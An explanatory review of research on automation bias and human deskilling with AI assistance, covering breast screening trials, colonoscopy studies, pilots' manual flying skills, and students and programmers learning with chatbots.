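The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it would have occurred even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, because screening found more cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those found between screenings.

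Because women were assigned to the groups at random, about as many in the control group presumably had similar tumours that had not been found by the end of the follow-up. Some of these will show up at the next screening, which would mean that screening with AI found tumours like them earlier. Others might never cause illness. Finding such tumours is overdiagnosis, which can lead to unnecessary treatment. In the safety analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, so they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind never do. The European panel is more optimistic, because most of the extra cancers in the full trial were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from the next round of screening should help to show how many of the extra cancers were found early and how many were overdiagnosed.

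### When the rating is wrong

MASAI measured the average result with an AI that was usually right. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on what happens when the AI is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each scan. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

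| Experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right. When they were wrong, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as beginners but still rated fewer than half of the scans correctly. A trainee who works with a reliable AI may therefore look as good as a senior colleague until the AI makes a mistake.

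The experiment had no condition without AI, a limitation reported in Diagnostic Imaging. As in the second Lahore trial, the gap between results with right and wrong advice therefore combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. Some of the 12 scans may also have been hard to rate whatever the AI advised. A rating in a neighbouring category counted as an error even if the patient would have received the same care.

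*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing comparison. Ten experienced readers from England's screening programme read 60 scans without AI, and read them again with AI six weeks later while a camera tracked their eyes. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the scans. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it. With AI, the readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these scans, which suggests that they searched less thoroughly when the AI had marked nothing.

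False alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. On 14 normal scans that the AI had wrongly marked, readers cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal scan that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with AI, although it had put three marks on the scan. The marks had suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured readers.

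The study was small and used unusually difficult scans, and everyone read them without AI first. The readers were also new to using AI, as Hall (2026) points out in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Still, the result is a warning for any programme that shows readers a low score before they look, because without a mark to examine and reject, they have nothing to check.

### A warning after the radiologist has decided

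*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a different arrangement, used in Germany's PRAIM study. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and if either found it suspicious, it went to a conference. For each scan, each radiologist could choose whether to use AI-supported software from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers.

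The software tagged the least suspicious scans, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the list of waiting cases. It had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist read the scan without help, and a warning appeared only if they called it normal, showing the suspicious area and prompting them to reconsider. This resembles the designs in which a person answers first, but it has an important advantage, because the radiologist has to deal with advice only when it strongly conflicts with their own reading.

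The safety net issued 2,233 warnings among 260,739 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, so Eisemann and colleagues' statement that they would otherwise have gone unnoticed may be slightly too strong. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and only two or three years of follow-up will show whether they were right.

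After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same. As in MASAI, many of the extra cancers were in situ.

The adjustment matters a great deal here, because the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of only about 8%. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they chose their software, and some of them read the tagged scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest. They had practical reasons, such as a zoom function that the AI software lacked at first. This left the AI group with more of the easy scans, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method in several ways and it held up well, but a randomised trial like MASAI doesn't depend on such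 corrections.

PRAIM also provides weak evidence that the "normal" tag made readers less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a warning. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, where the software had rated the scans but neither radiologist used it for the report, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. These numbers are small and unadjusted, and the gap may be due to different radiologists reading the scans. If the effect is real, it is much smaller than the gain from the safety net.

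Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the tagged scans. Radiologists would have 57% fewer scans to read, recalls would fall by 15%, and detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. But the AI would decide those cases, and the 20 cancers that people found among them would have gone undetected at that screening.

### Three designs compared

| | MASAI | Dratsch's experiment | PRAIM |
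|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether one person or two read the scan | Nothing; it suggests a category | Which scans carry a "normal" tag or can trigger a warning |
| When the radiologist learns its view | Score before reading, marks after a first look | Before giving a rating | "Normal" tag before reading, warning after calling a scan normal |
| Whether a second person looks | Only at a score of 10, or if the first reader asks | No | Always |

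The good results in MASAI and PRAIM are compatible with the bad ones in the experiments. Suppose that 100 women have cancer, and that the AI marks 90 of the tumours and misses ten. If readers' detection rate for the ten missed tumours falls from 71% to 39%, as it did for Taib's readers, they find about three fewer cancers. If the marks raise their detection rate for the other 90 by five percentage points, they find four or five more. The programme then finds more cancers overall, but women whose tumours the AI misses are worse off than they would have been without it.

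MASAI's design exposes these women the most because it removes the second reader from scans with low scores, where the AI's missed cancers are. In earlier studies of the same software, only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening. PRAIM kept two readers for every scan. In 152,970 of the 260,739 cases in its AI group, only one reader used the AI, so the other could disagree without having seen the AI's result. But this arrangement saves no readings, and saving readings was one of MASAI's main aims.

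A programme could reduce MASAI's risk and keep most of the saving by sending a random 5% of low-scoring scans to a second radiologist who cannot see the score. This would add less than 5% to the number of readings and show how many cancers the first readers were overlooking, though a clear answer might take years because so few of these scans contain cancer. Neither study tested this.

### What MASAI did not measure

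The trial's outcomes cover cancers, recalls, workload and cost, but not how well radiologists read mammograms without AI after using it for years. Women joined the trial over 20 months, and each group had one round of either AI-supported or ordinary screening.

The trial's design could also have hidden a loss of skill. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read scans from the AI group or the control group. Because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, any decline in their skill would have lowered both groups' results and might not have appeared in the comparison. They could also expect to read without AI in about half their sessions, which is far more practice than Bainbridge's short period of manual control in every shift. A hospital that adopts the system for all its scans would remove that practice.

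The readers were also experienced. Fifteen of the 16 had worked in breast imaging for more than two years, and only those 15 could read alone. They had learned through ordinary double reading. A radiologist who trains after the change will see a score on every scan from the first day, and Dratsch's figures suggest that beginners are the most likely to follow a wrong score. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much if studies show it to be safe. The evidence of skill loss among endoscopists who used AI makes this concern plausible.

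According to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Lång's team is now running the AI on the control group's scans. The team can then compare how radiologists read low-scoring and high-scoring scans when they could see the score and when they couldn't. This will show how the AI changed their decisions during the trial, but not how well they could read scans without it several years later.

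Larger trials will have more time to find out. England's EDITH trial is to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026), and recruitment has begun (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Its stated purpose is to see whether AI can improve early detection. With little extra work, the trial could also measure radiologists' skill by having each of them read the same kind of test set without AI once a year, including some cancers that the AI is known to miss.

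## Colonoscopy in Poland and manual flying: skills that go unused

The breast screening studies did not show how well radiologists read without AI once they are used to it. Researchers in Poland studied this question in colonoscopy and found that doctors' unaided work had become worse after only three months with AI.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are small growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so hospitals use the rate to judge quality.

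Detection software analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp, usually with a box on the screen and sometimes with a sound. The doctor decides whether the mark is right and whether to remove the growth. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to steer the camera behind every fold. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

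### Three months with AI on some days

Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the tool.

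The 19 doctors were veterans. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6.0-point fall in unaided work has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Performance fell at all four centres and among most of the doctors with enough procedures to compare.

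In the last row of the table, doctors using AI did no better than they had without it a few months earlier. If AI adds anything like eight points, they should have reached a detection rate of about 36%. So whatever lowered detection may have affected days with AI as well as days without it. Doctors may have become less careful in general, or fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas.

Budzyń and colleagues also use these figures to question the results of detection software trials. In many of these trials, the doctors in the comparison group use AI part of the time. If that makes them worse on the days without it, the trials overstate the AI's benefit, and some of the 8.1 points come from the comparison group's weaker performance.

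### Other explanations for the fall

Because the study compares two periods, anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. The later patients included more men and more people under sedation, but Budzyń and colleagues reply that both changes would normally raise the detection rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). But the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those over 60, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

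Workload is a more serious worry. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres gave the free slots to patients on the waiting list, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors were not necessarily busier, since these patients replaced others. However, people who have waited a long time may be less likely to have adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the change could have distorted the result. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

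In patients with at least one detected adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.9 in both periods, which fits a change in patients slightly better than a change in doctors. Less careful inspection should usually lower that average too, because doctors would miss some adenomas in patients who have several. However, the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, did not fall either, but doctors found few in either period.

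The decline was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 male doctors, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest at the start, and Budzyń and colleagues concede that unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing else has changed.

The researchers chose the short period on purpose. Doctors' skills might drift for many reasons over several years, whereas experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. This is sensible, but it also makes it harder to believe that a few months of part-time AI use erased a skill built up over decades.

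The researchers have become more cautious. They had told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In a reply to letters in the same journal in December 2025, they described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### What later studies found

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which needs no laboratory result. Yuichi Mori also took part in the Polish study.

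| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because they were still learning, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

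Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of a hospital's endoscopy rooms for three years and compared 4,712 matched patients. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) confirms that the doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, much as in Poland. Their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced kept up a higher rate in their unaided work, and the others showed no significant change. But every doctor had some exposure to AI, and ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden a loss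 of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That finding and the Norwegian and Japanese results make a quick and general loss of skill look doubtful. It is still quite possible that some doctors do worse on days without AI.

### Lost skill or lowered attention

A doctor may miss an adenoma because they fail to recognise it when looking straight at it. They may also miss one they would have recognised, because they are used to waiting for the AI's box to appear and search less carefully. Only the first is deskilling in the strict sense. Budzyń and colleagues use "deskilling" in their title, but they suggest that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI, which describes a loss of attention.

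Doctors who have lost a skill need practice, while those whose attention has slipped may only need a reminder that the AI is off. Several tests could show which has happened.

| Test | Result if skill is lost | Result if attention has slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Take the AI away completely | Detection recovers slowly, with practice | Detection recovers within days |
| Have doctors look for known polyps in recorded videos, knowing it is a test | They find fewer than they used to | They find as many as they used to |
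| On days without AI, remind a random half of the doctors that it is off | The reminder makes little difference | The reminded doctors find more |
| Track doctors' eyes on days without AI | They look at polyps and pass over them | Their eyes never reach some of the polyps |

The eye-tracking test is the least clear-cut, because knowing where to look is part of the skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved around less while AI was running. This resembles what happened to the mammogram readers in England, but the doctors in the experiment were using AI, whereas the Polish drop occurred on days without it.

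For now, attention seems the more likely explanation for whatever part of the Polish drop is real. The doctors were very experienced, the change came fast, and they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI.

### Accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where inattention is a less likely explanation, because the workers knew the tool had gone for good. A Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees had used a specialised program for more than a decade to track fixed assets, such as equipment, and calculate how much value they lost each year. The program followed fixed rules and was not AI. In 2015, the firm replaced its accounting systems with one that did not automate this work, so its accountants had to do the calculations by hand, typically in a spreadsheet.

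The researchers held 18 interviews with 16 people, some of them at the company that sold the program. The accountants had lost some of their expertise during the years of automation and now had to relearn complex procedures, where they thought mistakes were likely. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this latent deskilling. While the program ran, the accounts were correct, so nobody had reason to notice that the accountants could no longer produce them unaided. The group's later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), describes a feedback loop. Reliance on automation makes workers complacent, so they stop maintaining their skills and checking the output, and managers may not notice either.

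The evidence is thinner than in the Polish study in one respect, because nobody tested the accountants before or after. It relies on what people remembered, and only two of the employees in the first round of interviews were directly involved in managing fixed assets. They were also getting used to a new system, so some of their difficulties may have come from unfamiliar software.

### Which skills pilots lose

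Airlines have worried about this problem for longer than hospitals have. An autopilot can fly most of a route, but the pilots must take over if it disconnects.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, even if they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This is only a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests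 that pilots get some practice from actively following what the autopilot is doing.

Hand-flying skills can fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, kept to the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This is compatible with Casner's findings, since a pilot can fly less precisely and still fly safely. Casner's pilots had more serious problems when they had to work out where they were or what had gone wrong.

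If skills fade in medicine as they do in aviation, doctors may stay good at handling an endoscope but need more practice to keep searching systematically and questioning what they see on the screen. This is only an analogy, and nobody has measured how quickly the separate skills of colonoscopy fade.

### Air France 447

In June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its speed sensors gave inconsistent readings, probably because ice crystals had blocked them. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It fell into the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

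In its final report in 2012, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, listed among the causes the crew's inappropriate control inputs, their failure to connect the loss of speed readings with the right procedure, and their failure to recognise the stall despite a stall warning. The two co-pilots, who were flying when the autopilot disconnected, had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude. The BEA called for regular exercises in manual handling, including stalls at high altitude.

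According to the BEA, nobody had taught the co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, so they had not lost that skill through disuse, although people often cite the accident as an example of deskilling. Much of what went wrong was also a failure of diagnosis. The crew did not understand what was happening, and more hand-flown landings in good weather might not have helped them.

### What US regulators ask, and whether it works

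Since 2019, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule has required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand at low speed, after losing reliable speed readings, and during departures and arrivals on instruments. Pilots must also practise recovering from a full stall. The FAA's non-binding advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. Neither document sets a minimum number of hours.

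It is hard to show that any of this prevents accidents. Fatal airline crashes are too rare for a trial to detect an effect on them, and aircraft, weather forecasts and procedures have improved at the same time. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that figure, it is difficult to tell whether encouraging manual flying leads pilots to do more of it, let alone whether it improves safety.

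The better evidence comes from simulators and shows that the kind of practice matters. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) presented 18 airline pilots with emergencies they had rehearsed many times, including stalls. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had practised what to do but had little practice in recognising when to do it. In a small experiment, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had trained with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with a later surprise than those who had trained with predictable ones.

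There is fairly good evidence that recent practice maintains pilots' manual precision, and some evidence that unpredictable practice helps them deal with surprises. It is plausible but unproven that better simulator performance leads to fewer crashes.

### Scheduled work without AI

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend "deliberate AI-off practice" in routine work or in simulation. Bainbridge made a similar recommendation for plant operators.

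But the Polish centres already had many days without AI, and almost half of their colonoscopies were unaided. If the drop in detection was real, it happened despite this practice. The Japanese hospital had a similar mixture and saw no drop. Simply switching the AI off from time to time therefore can't be counted on to protect doctors' skills.

Doctors practising without AI may lack feedback. A pilot who drifts off the approach path sees the needle move at once and can correct the error. A doctor who misses an adenoma sees nothing unusual and goes on to the next patient, so a day without AI gives practice in searching but no information about what the doctor missed. Hospitals could supply that information by recording unaided procedures and running the software on the video afterwards. Doctors could then review anything the software marked that they had not examined.

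Better still, the software could run silently and mark a suspected polyp only if the doctor was about to move on without looking at it. The safety net in the German mammography study worked on this principle. The doctor would search unaided, and the patient would keep most of the benefit of the AI. This would need testing, because doctors might learn to rely on the late warning just as they rely on the early one.

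### Measuring unaided performance

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. A combined figure could hide a decline in unaided work, much as the accountants' correct reports hid the decline in theirs.

This is practical for a whole hospital, but the adenoma detection rate is an imprecise measure of one doctor's performance. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and as many after it. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each across the two periods combined. Changes in one doctor's quarterly figures would therefore mostly reflect chance.

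Testing doctors on recorded videos with known polyps would give a quicker answer, since every doctor would face the same polyps and nobody would have to wait for enough suitable patients. It would also put no patient at risk. But doctors who know they are being tested will concentrate, so the test would measure what they are capable of. By comparing the results with the figures from ordinary unaided work, which show how doctors actually perform, a hospital could tell whether they had lost skill or were paying less attention.

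In AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, suggests building such tests into the AI itself, so that it periodically quizzes or coaches the user. His model is the simulator test that airline pilots must pass every six months, although the US rules are somewhat looser. Captains need a check or simulator training every six months, other pilots need them less often, and airlines with an approved alternative programme can use different intervals. The principle still applies, because airlines test pilots whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

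According to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*, the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to show they can perform a task without AI before they may use AI for it. This addresses the risk that novices never learn the skill. But a doctor who passes can still lose the skill later, so the hospital would have to repeat the check to detect that loss.

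### What practice costs the patient

Pilots can practise manual flying in a simulator or on a clear day with a colleague ready to take over. But when a doctor practises without AI, the patient may get a worse examination.

Suppose a hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies a year, 100 of them without AI so that doctors can practise. If AI adds 8.1 points to the detection rate, doctors will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients during those 100 procedures. Suppose also that the software is out of order for another 20 procedures, and that practice prevents a six-point drop in detection in those. Doctors will then find adenomas in about one more patient. To break even, the practice would also have to raise detection by about 0.8 points in the 880 colonoscopies with AI, for instance because doctors who search actively notice polyps that the software misses. That is possible, but no study has measured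 it.

How much patients lose when doctors work without AI depends on the hospital. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the detection rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it. In another trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, doctors who already found many adenomas did not improve significantly with AI, and the experienced Norwegian doctors did not improve either. A hospital with doctors like these could schedule work without AI with little loss to patients.

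A missed adenoma also doesn't necessarily become cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, reports that most of the additional adenomas AI finds are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cases of bowel cancer or fewer deaths. A conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network found cancer between 6 and 36 months after colonoscopy in 0.21% of patients before AI was introduced and 0.11% afterwards. That is encouraging, but the study compares two periods, so it has the same weakness as the Polish study. Anyone who accepts the conference result as evidence for AI can't dismiss the Polish result merely because of its design.

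Given this uncertainty, recorded videos and simulators are the better place to start. They take staff time but don't make any patient's care worse, and they can include rare lesions that a doctor might not see for months.

### Skills that can be given up

Some skills may not be worth maintaining. Wachter no longer knows how to read a map and does not mind. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalls worrying that younger colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many of those complications without open surgery. This is one surgeon's recollection, and it leaves out the patients who had complications before the technology improved.

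Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They think this becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, but that losing a skill is a problem if the worker remains accountable for the task and can't respond when the automation fails. By this test, the accountants had lost skills they needed, because an accountant can be legally responsible for errors in a tax report even if a program calculated the figures.

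How much unaided skill doctors need for colonoscopy depends on how the AI fails. If it stops working altogether, the hospital can usually postpone the appointment, whereas a pilot over the Atlantic has to keep flying. Keeping every doctor at peak unaided performance just for that would be wasteful. But if the software is working and fails to mark a polyp, the doctor gets no warning and is the only person looking. AI's benefit is smaller or less consistent for sessile serrated lesions, a type of polyp that can also lead to cancer. Doctors should therefore stay able to find these lesions unaided, and a test containing only the polyps AI finds easily would not show whether they can.

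## Pupils and programmers learning with an AI assistant

A pupil learning algebra, or a programmer trying an unfamiliar tool, may never acquire the skill if the AI does the work that would have taught it, whereas an experienced doctor who works with AI could lose a skill they already have. Learners are also easier to study than experts, because researchers can give an assistant to a randomly chosen group, take it away an hour later and set everyone the same test.

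### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, the teacher first explained the topic and solved examples on the board. The pupils then practised on set problems with whatever help their group had, and afterwards took an exam on the same kinds of problem with no books, notes or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

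One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4 instructed only to act as a maths tutor. A third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had hidden instructions, written with teachers' help, to offer hints one step at a time instead of answers. These instructions also included the correct solutions.

| Group | Practice, compared with textbook group | Exam without AI, compared with textbook group |
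|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat (GPT Base) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hints (GPT Tutor) | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences. If the textbook group had averaged 50 marks out of 100 in the exam, the ordinary chat group would have averaged about 41.

Judging by the chat logs, a likely reason is that most pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked for the answer and copied it onto their practice sheets, so they practised very little mathematics before the exam. They also copied many mistakes, because GPT-4 gave the right answer only 51% of the time.

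GPT Tutor differed from the other chatbot both in withholding answers and in having the correct solutions, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from copying and how much from studying wrong mathematics. Current models rarely get a school maths problem wrong, so any harm from errors should have largely disappeared by now. Any harm from copying may have grown, because a pupil who can trust the answer has even less reason to work it out.

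The pupils did not notice the harm. Those with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those given hints thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they had. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, even high-achieving pupils were too optimistic. Pupils who feel a tool is helping have no reason to use it differently, and teachers who mark only the practice sheets will see an improvement.

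GPT Tutor prevented most or all of the harm, but its users scored no higher on the exam than the textbook group, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. One possible reason is that a pupil who receives a hint at each step never has to decide what to do next, which is much of what an exam tests. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested a single tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering", so a more sophisticated tutor might do better.

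### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant running on GPT-4o that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

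The programmers who had AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so one of these figures is slightly wrong. A gap of either size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time, so an employer who looked only at the finished code would have preferred the AI group, even though it had learned less.

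The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this taught them to debug. Reviewing AI-written code requires the same skill, so an assistant that spares beginners these errors may leave them less able to supervise it later.

The conditions probably encouraged people to delegate to the AI. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid a flat $150, though participants also knew that a quiz would follow. Many employers set similar priorities. Shen and Tamkin also struggled to stop participants in the no-AI group from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of them did, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did.

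### Six ways to use the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted them into six groups by what they asked it for. The table uses simplified names for the groups.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
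| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

People in the last three rows learned about as much as those without AI. They all used the assistant to understand the code and not only to produce it. The seven who asked only about concepts were also quicker than everyone except those who delegated everything.

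Anthropic states that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link, so this table alone doesn't justify advice on how to use an assistant. The programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway. Suppose that half of the programmers would have scored 85% without AI and the other half 49%, which gives the actual average of 67%. Suppose also that AI takes 17 points off everyone's score, however they use it. The stronger half would then score 68% and the weaker half 32%. The people in the last three rows of the table actually averaged 69%, and those in the first three rows averaged 33%. The data are therefore consistent with asking good questions having made no difference to the scores.

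The groups are also tiny. The 86% is the average of two people, and Shen and Tamkin divided the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring after they knew the scores. A proper test would randomly assign some programmers to ask only about concepts and others to request finished code. Even then, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that researchers can assign an interface but not how people think while using it. One person may read hints passively, while another checks every line of a finished answer.

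Access to AI does not always reduce learning. Fan describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people took a test without AI. Those who had previously used an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, though they too had chosen to ask rather than been assigned to.

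People also respond differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. When the lawyers later worked without AI, the senior ones who had used it did better than those who had not. The junior ones who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers took this to mean that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

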